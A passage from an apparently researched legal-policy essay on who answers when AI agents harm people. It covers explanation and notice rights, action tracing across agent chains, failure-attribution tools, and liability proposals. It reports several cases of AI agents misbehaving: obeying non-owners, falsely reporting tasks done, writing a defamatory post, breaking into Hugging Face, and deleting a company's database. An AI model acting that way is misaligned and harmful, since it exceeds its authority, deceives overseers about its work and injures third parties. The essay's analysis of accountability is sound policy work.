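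The Article 86 right to an explanation probably does very little in practice yet, because the postponed rules include those that classify Annex III systems as high-risk (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Under the exemption for older systems, an AI leasing agent on sale today could remain outside Article 86 indefinitely if its design doesn't change significantly. The deployer's duty to tell people that it is using a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them also starts in December 2027, so until then people may not know to ask for an explanation.

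### Adverse-action notices in the United States

In the United States, the applicant's best chance of learning about the income check is an adverse-action notice. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires anyone who refuses her because of a consumer report to give her one. The notice must name the reporting agency, give its contact details, and tell her that she can get a free copy of the report within sixty days and dispute mistakes in it. This would save her most of the phone calls in the European example.

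The notice must also state that the agency did not make the decision and cannot explain it. This is nearly the opposite of SCHUFA. This statement makes sense when a landlord reads a report and weighs it against other information, but it is misleading when the leasing agent refuses everyone the report marks as too poor. The applicant would learn who supplied the information, but the landlord or contractor would remain responsible for a decision that neither had considered.

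The duty to send an adverse-action notice helps only if someone recognises that there was a report. If the agent found the income-checking firm on its own, the contractor may not know that it owes a notice. If the contractor sends none, the affected person will probably have to rely on a regulator, because most federal courts have held that individuals cannot sue over missing notices.

The Act deals better with layers of suppliers. A reseller, which combines other agencies' data without keeping its own database, has five business days after receiving a dispute to determine whether it caused the error. If it did not, it must send the dispute to the agency that supplied the data and later report the result to the consumer. If the income-checking firm were a reseller and the payroll-data firm a reporting agency, the applicant would not have to find the payroll firm herself. A similar rule for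 agents would help, because the company that called a tool can trace it much more easily than she can.

Applicants for credit have a stronger right to reasons. Under Regulation B, a creditor must normally tell an applicant its decision within thirty days of receiving a completed application, and must give specific reasons for a refusal or tell her how to get them. Saying that she failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. If an intermediary sends the notice for several creditors, it must name each one. These rules would suit the rental chain well, but a federal appeals court held in *Laramore v. Ritchie Realty* (2005) that applying to rent a flat is not applying for credit.

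### What agent documentation offers outsiders

All these rights depend on a company's ability to connect a complaint to something its agent did. *When Agents Act Unwatched*, a study dated August 2026, examined whether public descriptions of agents show how a company could do this. Hanjing Shi and Dominic DiFranzo of Lehigh University collected 63 items published since 2020: 46 research papers and 17 other documents, such as technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. They chose items detailed enough to show how an agent's software controls its actions.

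One person coded each item, generally marking a feature as present, partial, unclear or absent. Contestability counted as present only if there was a way to challenge an action and obtain a review or remedy. A feedback form with no documented review did not qualify.

| Feature | Clearly present, of 63 |
|---|---|
| Tools the agent can use | 40 |
| Monitoring or records of its actions | 37 |
| Effects on third parties | 30 |
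| A check before a consequential action | 6 |
| A way to undo or repair the effects | 2 |
| A way to challenge an action | 1 |

Only one of the 63 items had a clear way to challenge an action, and it was a general framework for designing contestable AI, not a description of an agent in use. Another 28 described such a process only partially. The study doesn't count how many of the 30 items with clear effects on third parties offered notice or an appeal, but at most one of them can have had a clear way to challenge an action.

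These numbers don't show how often real companies accept complaints. Most of the items were research papers, whose writers had little reason to describe an appeals process, and a company might run one without mentioning it in technical documents. No second person independently coded the items, which matters because many codes fell between present and absent. The numbers are better evidence of what agent designers consider part of the product. Designers describe in detail how an agent books a flight, but they seldom explain how another passenger could get the booking corrected.

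Shi and DiFranzo propose giving each consequential action an identifier that an affected person can quote. If the refusal email had included one, the applicant could have asked every company about the same event without knowing which agent did what. The income-checking firm could have looked up the request instead of searching for her name. Under their proposal, she would also see only the action that concerned her, its basis, the organisation responsible and how to get it corrected. This shorter record would protect other people's data and be easier to read than a full log. The identifier would work across several companies only if each passed it on.

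### The cost of appeals

Businesses can reasonably object to giving everyone such rights. If one in a thousand of the 1.1 billion job applications in Mobley's lawsuit had led to an appeal, and each review had taken fifteen minutes, employers would have spent 275,000 hours on appeals. Applicants' AI agents could greatly increase that total by automatically contesting every rejection. Detailed explanations could also show dishonest applicants what to fake.

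But many appeals, like the rental applicant's, only require someone to check a fact, not reconsider a judgement. Comparing her payslip and date of birth with the record takes minutes. Knowing the income threshold doesn't help her cheat if she has to prove her income. Secrecy is easier to justify for a fraud detector, because criminals could use a list of warning signs to avoid them. A regulator could examine the detector on her behalf, much as the CJEU requires for trade secrets.

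Existing law also allows companies to filter out abuse. American reporting agencies can reject frivolous disputes, and businesses that supply them with data can ignore direct disputes from credit-repair companies, which often send them in bulk. The GDPR lets controllers refuse or charge for manifestly unfounded or excessive requests. Arendt's *EU Commission unveils Digital Omnibus* reports that the Commission's data proposal would extend this power to requests from people who abuse their access rights for unrelated purposes.

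When appeals are limited, people who were wrongly refused still bear the consequences. An income-checking firm that had to handle complaints would have more reason to ask for a date of birth from the start.

Speed is harder to provide, because a month is a normal deadline for correcting a record but far too long to hold a flat. American employers must give job applicants a copy of a background report before rejecting them because of it, while landlords only have to send a notice after a refusal. If the leasing agent had shown the applicant the income figure and given her a day to dispute it, she could have sent her payslips while the flat was still available.

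## Tracing an action back to a responsible company

An identifier in the refusal email would help the applicant only if the companies had kept records that matched it. Whether she wants the mistake corrected or compensation for it, someone has to establish five facts:

1. which agent sent the refusal
2. for whom it was acting
3. what that party had authorised it to do
4. who gave the instruction that led to the refusal
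5. which other agents handled the task, and what each passed on

The answers can point to different parties. The contractor authorised the leasing agent, one of the contractor's employees typed in the criteria, the landlord benefits from the work, and the wrong figure came from another company's agent.

The fifth fact is usually the hardest to establish from outside. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that writes a financial report by delegating the searching, document reading and calculation to three other agents. If a profit figure is wrong, the reader has only the first agent's summary from which to trace the error.

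### The legal attribution gap

In their November 2026 paper, Blycha and colleagues list six questions that the law must be able to answer about every act by an AI agent. They call the lack of quick, reliable answers the "legal attribution gap". The right-hand column below applies their questions to the rental example.

| Element | Question | In the rental example |
|---|---|---|
| Legal persons | For whom does the agent act? | The contractor, the landlord or the platform |
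| Authority and delegation | Did that person have authority for this act, and did it pass properly to the agent, or from one agent to another? | Whether the leasing agent could send her details to an outside firm |
| Capacity | Is that person legally able to act? | Rarely in doubt for a company, but a child cannot make some contracts |
| Rights and obligations | What rights and duties follow from the act? | Whether the income report entitles her to a notice |
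| Enforceability | Can anyone enforce them, and how? | Whether she can get the record corrected |
| Liability | Who is liable for any loss, and for how much? | Who pays if her next flat costs more |

The proposed remedy, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), would use registers and software to check an agent's authority before it acts. Suppose a company's treasury agent asks a bank's agent to make a payment. Both companies have registered their agents, and each entry ties the agent to a responsible company and a defined version of the system. They have also written the relevant contracts and spending limits in ordinary language and code.

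The treasury agent sends a signed statement of its authority, which the bank's software checks against the register. A program attached to each agent, called the legal interlock, compares the payment with the coded terms and allows it, blocks it or refers it elsewhere. Each interlock signs a record of the terms it applied and the result, and other software later compares the two records.

This would help with disputed payments, where the parties often disagree about whether anyone authorised the payment, but it would have helped the applicant less. The contractor wanted an income check and the income-checking firm was willing to provide one, so every interlock could have approved the exchange even as the agents passed along someone else's salary.

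Blycha and colleagues also want all six questions answered as fast as agents act. That seems achievable for the first two, which better records could largely settle. Liability takes longer mainly because people disagree about what was reasonable, which they can do even when the record is perfect.

Parts of the design are still conceptual, and the paper lists empirical validation among its open questions. It also leaves open whether a company is bound by a signed statement that overstates its agent's authority. The company probably would be bound under the ordinary rule on apparent authority, because it issued the statement and the other side relied on it.

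### Finding the agent at fault

Even a complete log doesn't always show which agent caused a failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) covers 184 failures from 127 systems in which several agents worked together to answer questions. Three experts spent about 84 hours marking the agent and the step at fault. For each failure, they chose the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

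The researchers then tested whether language models could find the same mistakes. The models read each log all at once, read it one step at a time, or narrowed it down by repeatedly choosing the half that contained the error. The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step.

Later tools do better. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that at least 21% of Zhang's cases could not be reliably judged from the logs, which recorded what agents wrote but not the inputs they received. They assembled 220 failures with complete logs. When they removed the inputs and the description of the system, the same tool's accuracy in identifying the faulty step fell from 30% to 17%.

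Guo, Long and Zhang (2026), in *BLADE*, focus on handoffs between agents. Their tool checks whether each agent correctly used the information it received, which helps distinguish an agent that introduced an error from one that only repeated it. *ASCon* (2026) reports the highest scores of the four, though on a different dataset.

| Tool and test | Named the right agent | Named the right step |
|---|---|---|
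| Zhang and colleagues, 184 failures | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, 220 failures with complete logs | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| *ASCon*, a different dataset | 81.6% | 63.9% |
| Guo and colleagues, average of five test sets | 66.8% | 57.6% |
| Guo and colleagues, only the hand-built system from Zhang's set | 58.6% | 31.0% |

The last row allows the fairest comparison over time because Zhang's best method was tested on the same cases, and it identified the right step in only 8.8% of them. The other rows are hard to compare, partly because Chen's tool was given the correct answer to each task. Without the answers, its scores fell to 59.1% and 26.1%. *ReCast* (2026), another recent tool, found the faulty step 84% of the time on one dataset but only 36% and 27% of the time on two parts of Chen's dataset.

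Some high scores may also mean little. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that always blaming the last step, without reading the log, was right 67% to 96% of the time on their data. Several published tools still clearly beat that rule on other data.

Tracing an action is difficult largely because several agents are involved. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) left single-agent failures out of its tests because tools already do so well on them. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts marked 289 multi-agent logs and disagreed about the failing step in up to about 60% of cases. The paper argues that earlier tools scored badly partly because the tests accepted only one answer.

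For a court, this disagreement matters more than the scores. Under Zhang's rule, the mistake in the rental example is probably the income-checking agent's match, since correcting it would have saved the application. Under Chen's rule, a later agent is at fault if it was supposed to catch the error and missed it. If the leasing agent was supposed to verify income reports, the fault would lie with the start-up's product instead of the income-checking firm's. The answer depends on which agent should have checked the other's work, and the companies would be disputing that same question in court. A lawyer can use a tool to find where to look in a long log, but the tool's verdict should not count for much on its own.

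### When someone other than the owner gives the instruction

A log that correctly identifies the agent and its owner can still point to the wrong person. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents email accounts, chat channels and control of their own virtual computers, and invited twenty researchers to spend two weeks trying to break them. Some agents followed instructions from people who were not their owners. In other cases, someone impersonated an owner, or one agent spread unsafe practices to another.

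The researchers were looking for failures, so the study doesn't show how often this happens. The agents also resisted some of the attempts. But the study does show that a record should include how the agent verified a person's identity, because a display name proves very little. The agents could also edit their own operating instructions, so an investigator who copies them a week later may not be reading the ones the agent followed.

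The attack on the matplotlib maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, raised a different problem, because at first nobody knew who owned the agent. Shambaugh had rejected a small speed improvement from a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun (Willison, 2026, *12th February 2026*). The agent, which used the name MJ Rathbun, stayed active on GitHub while no one claimed responsibility, according to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*.

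Its operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. He called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source software unaided. He apologised and said he had neither commissioned the post nor read it before publication, The Decoder reports.

So Shambaugh got an apology and an explanation, but not the name of anyone he could sue. He could perhaps ask a court to make GitHub or another service disclose the account holder's details, as people do when an anonymous human defames them. The operator's explanation would also be hard to check without his records. It matters legally because a person who ordered the post is more clearly at fault than one who never saw it. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* called MJ Rathbun an "alleged" AI agent and noted that people had posed as agents on Moltbook,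 a social network for AI agents.

### One record through the rental chain

Four technical measures would make this kind of tracing easier: identifiers for agents, signed delegation, logs at each handoff, and registries.

The leasing agent first needs an identifier that stays the same from one request to the next. Many agents lacked one at the end of 2025. Staufer and colleagues found that only seven of the thirty agents they examined published stable technical identifiers that websites could check, while six presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers. For 21 of the thirty, no public document described telling people by default that they were dealing with an AI.

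Only ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests. A digital signature is made with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed a message and whether it has changed since. The signature proves that a request came from ChatGPT Agent, but not who gave the agent its task.

Signed delegation records who authorized an agent and what it may do. The contractor signs a statement allowing the leasing agent to screen applicants for one flat until 30 June and to request their income data. When the income-checking agent asks a payroll-data agent for help, it passes on a narrower permission to read one salary once. If the contractor had prohibited further delegation, the payroll-data agent could see that and refuse.

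Both sides then log each handoff. The logs in Chen's dataset are a good guide to what to keep: the agent's instructions and tools, everything it received, what it produced, and the result of every tool call. If every entry includes the reference number from the refusal email, the applicant's record might look like this.

| Handoff | What the log contains | Who signs it |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor to leasing agent | Permission to screen applicants; minimum income of €2,100 a month | Contractor |
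| Leasing agent to income-checking agent | Her name and postcode, but no date of birth | Start-up |
| Income-checking agent to payroll-data agent | The same name and postcode; permission to read one salary | Income-checking firm |
| Payroll-data agent to income-checking agent | €1,400 a month, with another person's date of birth | Payroll-data firm |
| Income-checking agent to leasing agent | Income too low; no date of birth | Income-checking firm |
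| Leasing agent to applicant | Refusal and reference number | Start-up |

An employee who compared the fourth entry with the applicant's passport could find the error in minutes. The record also shows why no agent detected it. The income-checking agent had the wrong date of birth but nothing to compare it with, and the leasing agent never received the date.

Finally, a registry would connect each identifier to a company that the applicant can write to or sue. The register in the proposed AI AGENT Act would list providers of certain consumer agents, but not every business that uses one. AULA's register would cover more parties, but its public entries would not name the responsible person, so the applicant would still need a procedure to obtain the name.

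### NIST's work on agent identity

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, is working on parts of this problem. In February 2026 it published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The paper's questions include what information an agent's identity must contain, whether that identity should last or change with each task, and how to issue and revoke an agent's keys.

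The proposed project would look at logs that trace an action to an agent and then to the human who gave the agent permission, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. It would adapt existing standards such as OAuth, which lets one service act on a user's account with another.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses. NIST has since published blog posts on the subject, including Booth (2026), *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, in October. But the project to demonstrate the technology was still only planned, according to the programme note for a talk by NIST's Ryan Galluzzo scheduled for 10 November (Galluzzo (2026), *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). Federal agencies also had no unified system for establishing the identity of their own agents, an official said in August (PYMNTS (2026),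 *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents*).

The concept paper raises the question of how to identify agents "in an enterprise architecture", meaning within an organisation's own systems. Identifying agents this way would help the contractor control its leasing agent, but it would help the applicant only if the contractor also had to show part of the record to her.

### Objections to keeping such records

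Privacy is one objection, since the applicant's log contains another person's salary and date of birth. Copying the whole log to every company would expose those details to more people. Each company could instead keep its own entries and share only the reference number and a hash, a short code computed from an entry's contents. Altering the entry would change its hash. Registries also raise a concern for private individuals, who might reasonably want to use an agent to criticise an employer without appearing on a public list. A registry could keep names confidential unless a court ordered their release, but hackers or a hostile government might still obtain them.

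Cost is a weaker objection, at least to analysing the logs. Guo and colleagues estimate that their tool analysed all 1,228 failures for about $1.90 in model fees. Storing complete logs and getting several companies to agree on a format would cost much more, so it would make sense to require full records only for actions that seriously affect people.

The objection about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, is harder to answer. Blycha and colleagues accept that a copy running on hardware outside the system's control would be unregistered, and propose that registered businesses refuse to deal with it. That could work for a bank, but it would not reliably have stopped MJ Rathbun from publishing a blog post, which requires very little cooperation from anyone else. Businesses would also have to recognise unregistered agents, some of which look like ordinary browsers.

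The defendant may also control the evidence. In the index by Staufer and colleagues, ten of the thirty agents provided detailed records of their actions, but these records are meant for customers rather than third parties. A company could delete an inconvenient log or never keep one. Missing records are harder to hide if both sides of each handoff log it, and a company could deposit hashes of its logs with an outside body. Some courts can presume facts against a company that fails to disclose evidence.

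A hash proves that a log entry has not changed, but not that it was true when it was made. In several cases in *Agents of Chaos*, agents reported finishing tasks when the state of the computer showed they had not. The log should therefore come from the software that carries out the action, not from the agent's description of it.

### An identified actor may owe no duty

Even if every company kept perfect records and the applicant proved that the income-checking firm supplied the wrong figure, the firm's duties under American credit-reporting law would depend on whether it is a consumer reporting agency or only supplied software.

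Similarly, if MJ Rathbun's operator gave his name, Shambaugh would know whom to sue for defamation, but a hobbyist operator would still have no deployer's duties under the EU AI Act.

Better records can identify a company that holds a legal role but could not otherwise be traced, and they can settle factual disputes between companies. They cannot make a company fit a role's legal definition if none does. A legislature could, however, write a new definition that relies on the records, for example by making whoever signed the first delegation answerable to the applicant.

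## Proposals that make one party answer for the whole chain

The rental applicant would need far fewer records if the law named one company that had to answer to her, whatever the others had done. Several proposals would do roughly this, but they differ on whether that company should be the business that deployed the agent, the developer that built it, or an "operator" that a statute designates in advance.

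### The deployer as employer

In *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020), the legal scholar Anat Lior proposed extending employers' vicarious liability to AI systems by analogy, with the system in the employee's place and the party using it in the employer's. That party benefits from the work, chooses the system and can stop using it.

The analogy still lacks an employee who did wrong. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin of Yale Law School suggested a way around this in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). Since a program has no intentions, they would have courts hold the people and companies that design and use it to objective standards, such as reasonable care. They argue that a business should not be able to lower its duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one. A court could then ask how a careful letting clerk would have treated the applicant. A clerk who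 refused her because of a record matched only by name and postcode would arguably have been careless, so the contractor would be liable without anyone having to explain what happened inside the model.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), compares agents to tools rather than employees. He said on 25 September 2026 that when a tool does what someone told it to, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, adds that Ferguson saw no need for new laws yet. Hennis (2026) reports in *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* that Ferguson also said companies had described systems as acting beyond human control, but audit trails later showed the systems following someone's instructions.

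That may be true of the incidents he had in mind, but not of every case in the public record. Nobody at OpenAI told its agents to break into Hugging Face, and nobody at PocketOS asked Cursor to delete the database. In both cases, people set the goal and the agents chose the harmful step. An employer generally answers for such steps if they are part of the job, so Lior's analogy covers more cases than Ferguson's.

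It is also unclear whose instructions count. Hennis notes that Reuters read the remarks as aimed at developers, but thinks they logically apply to whoever gave the instruction, often the deployer's own staff. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was both the developer and the party that gave the instruction. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, expects responsibility to fall on the people who designed the instructions, granted the authority and controlled the evidence, but no single company did all three in the PocketOS case.

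Ferguson's record suggests he would hesitate to blame a developer for its customers' instructions. In 2024 he dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews, and under his leadership the agency later cancelled that order. Individuals cannot sue under the FTC Act, so although Ferguson might support the applicant, his position gives the applicant no legal claim.

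### The view that existing law leaves no gap

If the deployer is already responsible for its software, new legislation may be unnecessary. Ferguson takes roughly this position, and the two rulings that Schneier discusses support it. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) disputes a common counterargument, that AI's unpredictability breaks the chain of causation. Herbosch has a good point, because a company that switches on an agent has helped cause what follows, even if it couldn't have predicted the exact steps.

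The no-gap view is persuasive when one company builds, runs and profits from the agent. From the customer's point of view, Air Canada appeared to do all three with its chatbot. The view is weaker in a chain, where the difficulty is often about duty rather than causation. Everyone can agree that the applicant lost the flat because of the wrong income report, yet disagree over whether the income-checking firm owed her a duty. Courts may also refuse to compensate a purely financial loss. In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (2 December 2026), Rossini found that essential gaps remained, especially for model developers.

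### When the deployer becomes a crumple zone

In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France flight 447 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot disconnected, the crew mishandled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. Automation had done most of the flying and then returned control to the pilots at the worst moment, but public accounts concentrated on the pilots' errors. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the crash to describe how blame settles on the nearest human. She calls a person who is blamed despite having had limited control a "moral crumple zone", because they protect the technological system from blame as a car's crumple zone protects the driver from impact.

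The letting contractor is in a similar position. It cannot see the start-up's instructions or correct the income-checking firm's matching. If it then disciplines the employee who typed in the criteria, the blame moves to someone with even less control.

The employment analogy itself raises doubts about choosing the deployer. In *Mersey Docks v Coggins & Griffith* (1946), a harbour authority hired out a crane and its driver to a company of stevedores, and the driver injured a man. Although the hire contract called the driver the stevedores' employee, the House of Lords held the harbour authority liable because the stevedores could tell him what to move but not how to work the crane. Similarly, the contractor can tell the leasing agent which flat to let, but the start-up and the laboratory largely determine how it does the job, so the analogy may support holding the agent builder liable instead.

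Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, a US bill introduced in 2025, is a far-reaching version of a deployer rule. It would protect a developer from civil liability for errors its product makes when a "learned professional" uses it to serve a client. According to the text on Congress.wiki, the developer would first have to publish information about the product's limitations and failure modes, and would lose the protection for recklessness or wilful misconduct. This makes some sense for a doctor who can check an AI diagnosis against a scan, but much less for an agent that takes hundreds of steps while the professional is asleep.

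Supporters of deployer liability can answer that Elish was mainly concerned with individuals, while a company can buy insurance, switch suppliers and treat compensation as a cost of business. The applicant also knows how to find the contractor. These are good reasons to let her claim from the contractor first, but they don't justify leaving the loss with the contractor, as happens when a supplier's liability cap prevents the contractor from recovering it.

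### Three American proposals for developer liability

Developers can test an agent before release and change how it behaves for every customer at once. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes liability as a direct financial incentive to do that testing before anyone gets hurt. Three proposals would put most or all of the responsibility on developers, but they cover very different situations.

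| | AI LEAD Act | Draft CLAIM Act | ARCH Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author and status | Senators Durbin and Hawley; introduced September 2025 | Representative Trahan; discussion draft, October 2026 | Future of Life Institute; model bill for states, July 2026 |
| Who is covered | Anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system | AI developers | Developers of the largest general-purpose models |
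| Harms | Injury, property damage, financial or reputational loss, serious distress | Harm that developers' agents cause | Catastrophes only |
| Fault | Carelessness, a broken promise or a defective product | None; reasonable care is no defence | None |
| Deployers | Liable for certain changes or misuse, or if the developer cannot answer for the harm | The draft is aimed at developers | Exempt from this Act, but not from other law |

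The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act*, S. 2937, would treat AI systems as products under federal law. A developer could be liable for designing a system carelessly, failing to warn of a foreseeable risk, breaking an express promise about the system, or selling it in an unreasonably dangerous condition. In the last case, the developer would be liable even if it had taken "all possible care". A claimant alleging defective design would usually have to identify a reasonable alternative that would have reduced a foreseeable risk.

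The bill could help an American rental applicant a good deal. Its definition of an AI system covers the income-checking agent, and its definition of harm includes financial injury, which the EU's revised Product Liability Directive leaves out. The alternative design is also obvious, because the firm could have asked for a date of birth. The applicant would not have to prove that the firm was a consumer reporting agency.

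But the definition of a developer is broad enough to cover the laboratory, the start-up and the income-checking firm, and each would answer only for its own product. If both agents worked as their makers intended and the mistake arose from connecting them, she might again have to argue about which maker should have anticipated it.

The deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the product or caused the harm by intentionally misusing it. A use the developer intended would count as neither modification nor misuse. Otherwise, a court would dismiss the claim against the deployer if the developer was in the lawsuit, within the court's reach and able to pay. If the developer was insolvent, beyond the court's reach or otherwise impossible to hold to account, the deployer could be held liable in its place and later seek reimbursement from it. Senator Marsha Blackburn's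 draft AI bill of March 2026 contains similar rules on modification and misuse, according to Mondaq.

The stand-in rule is the best idea in the bill, because the victim no longer carries the risk that a distant supplier disappears. But the bill seems to contradict itself when a developer and deployer both contributed to the harm. It would make each "jointly and severally liable" for only its own portion, although joint and several liability ordinarily covers the whole loss. The headings also refer to harm to a "business or consumer", but the list of people who may sue includes individuals and attorneys general and not companies, so PocketOS might have no claim.

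The bill's sponsors argue that AI companies rush products to market and leave society to pay for the harm. Their summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, lists supporters including the trial lawyers' association, several parents' groups and one AI company, Bria AI. National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) reports criticism that the bill is vague and could stifle innovation, and warns that it would apply to harm that happened before it passed. If a system kept learning after the developer sold it, it may also be hard to prove that it was defective at the time of sale. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

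Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released her draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes it as making it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Stanciuc reports that it would hold developers responsible even if they took reasonable care. That matters most to people like the tenant with the burst pipe, who may be unable to find anyone who was careless.

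The model bill is much narrower. Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), or ARCH Act, applies only to companies that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run and control a model capable of catastrophic harm. The harm must reach one of these levels, the first three counted over a single event or up to twelve months:

- at least 100 deaths
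- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- more than $1 billion in property damage
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or of something comparably important to the state

Under the bill, every frontier developer that contributed to the model would be liable for the full loss, and the developers would then divide it in proportion to their contributions. Deployers, agent builders and tool suppliers would be exempt, and developers could not use contracts to make them cover the cost. The bill would therefore do nothing for the applicant, the tenant or PocketOS, but its drafters wrote a second bill for ordinary harm. Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Products Liability Act* (2026) would treat a frontier developer as its model's manufacturer unless someone else had substantially and unforeseeably altered the model. Deployers and distributors could also be jointly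 and severally liable under that second bill.

### Weil's case for strict liability

Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out the theory behind many of these proposals. Under negligence law, a developer that takes every known precaution can release a model that nobody knows how to make reliably safe and owe nothing for the harm it still causes. Strict liability makes the developer account for the risk of that harm when deciding whether to release the model.

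Some harms, however, would be too large for any company to pay for, so the threat of liability deters too little. Weil proposes punitive damages in smaller cases that could have gone much worse. Suppose a developer's way of testing agents creates a 1% chance each year of a break-in that costs $10 million, and a 0.001% chance of a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion, none of which the company could pay. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $10 million a year. Break-ins happen once every hundred years on average, so a court would have to add $1 billion to each break-in award to make the company bear that cost.

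The logic is sound, but the result depends on a probability that nobody can measure well. If the true chance of catastrophe were ten times lower, the right addition would be $100 million. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages of more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, and here they would be a hundred times the compensation. Courts are unlikely to go that far on their own. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) judges existing law inadequate, as its title indicates.

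The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues for strict liability by comparing frontier AI with blasting and storing explosives, which American law treats as abnormally dangerous. It adds that victims can't prove carelessness when only the laboratory has the evidence. The usual common-law test excludes activities in common use, which would be a problem for a chatbot with a billion users. But training frontier models is not common, and a legislature can declare it abnormally dangerous, as the model bill does.

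### Innovation, open models and surprises

Critics say strict liability would discourage useful AI. A commentary in Lawfare replies that it only makes developers pay for the harm they cause, so a model that does more good than harm should still be profitable. This holds if developers can charge for most of the good they do. If a model helps a scientist find a drug, the developer may earn a few dollars in API fees while patients get nearly all the benefit. A developer that is liable for all the harm but earns only a small share of the benefit could then decide not to release a worthwhile product.

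Open-weight models are a harder case. A company that publishes its model cannot withdraw the copies, see what people do with them or charge more for dangerous uses. The ARCH Act would make the company liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years after the release, including those caused by models that others derive from the original. A cautious company might stop publishing its best models, which would leave researchers and small businesses more dependent on a few laboratories. But publishing a model that nobody can recall is also risky. The five-year limit, the foreseeability requirement and the high threshold for harm seem a fair attempt at a compromise, although a developer in another country might ignore the Act.

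Developers also object to paying for harm they could not have foreseen. The AI LEAD Act partly reflects this objection, since claims about design and warnings depend on foreseeable risks, although its definition of a design includes "unexpected skills or behaviors". The objection is weak when the goal is compensation, because someone has to bear an unforeseeable loss, and the tenant with the ruined furniture foresaw it no better than the developer did. It is stronger when the goal is deterrence, because a company cannot avoid a danger it knows nothing about, but strict liability does give the company a reason to look for such dangers.

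Other legislators would protect developers instead. In April 2026, OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would limit developers' liability for "critical harms" if they had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports (Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026)). The bill covers harms that cause at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, which is nearly the same threshold as in the previous proposal.

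### Lawsuits instead of new rules

The Trump administration favours liability but not new legislation to impose it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that "the best way to guarantee safety is that the creators are liable" (Stanciuc). Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, think existing liability laws would work better than new rules, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). An earlier federal framework had opposed holding developers responsible when third parties misuse their tools (The Fulcrum).

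Bessent's statement goes further than the law he relies on, which often requires proof of carelessness or a defect. Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told Eastland that it is unsettled whether AI companies are responsible for securing their models or whether users share the responsibility. Lawsuits could eventually settle this, but the first victims would have to pay for the litigation. Roll Call reports that Senator Hawley's call for new AI regulation has put him at odds with the White House and much of his party.

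### A single operator chosen by statute

"Deployer" and "developer" describe what companies do, and several companies may do both. A legislature could instead create a role solely to assign liability. An expert group advising the European Commission suggested this in 2019, and the European Parliament built on the idea in a draft regulation it sent the Commission in October 2020.

The Parliament's *frontend operator* has some control over the risks of running the AI system and benefits from running it. The *backend operator* continuously defines the system's features and provides data and essential support. Operators of high-risk systems would have been strictly liable, up to €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and some financial losses, and would have had to carry insurance. Operators of other systems would have had to pay unless they could show they had taken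 due care, for example by choosing a suitable system, monitoring it and installing updates.

In the rental example, the contractor would be the frontend operator and the start-up a backend operator. The laboratory might also be a backend operator, since it keeps the model running, and the income-checking firm could arguably qualify because it supplies essential data. The expert group would have held the operator with more control liable, which invites a dispute about control before the victim is paid. The Parliament chose joint and several liability, so the victim could claim the full amount from any operator, and the operators could dispute their shares afterwards. This is better for the victim, but it no longer makes a single party responsible.

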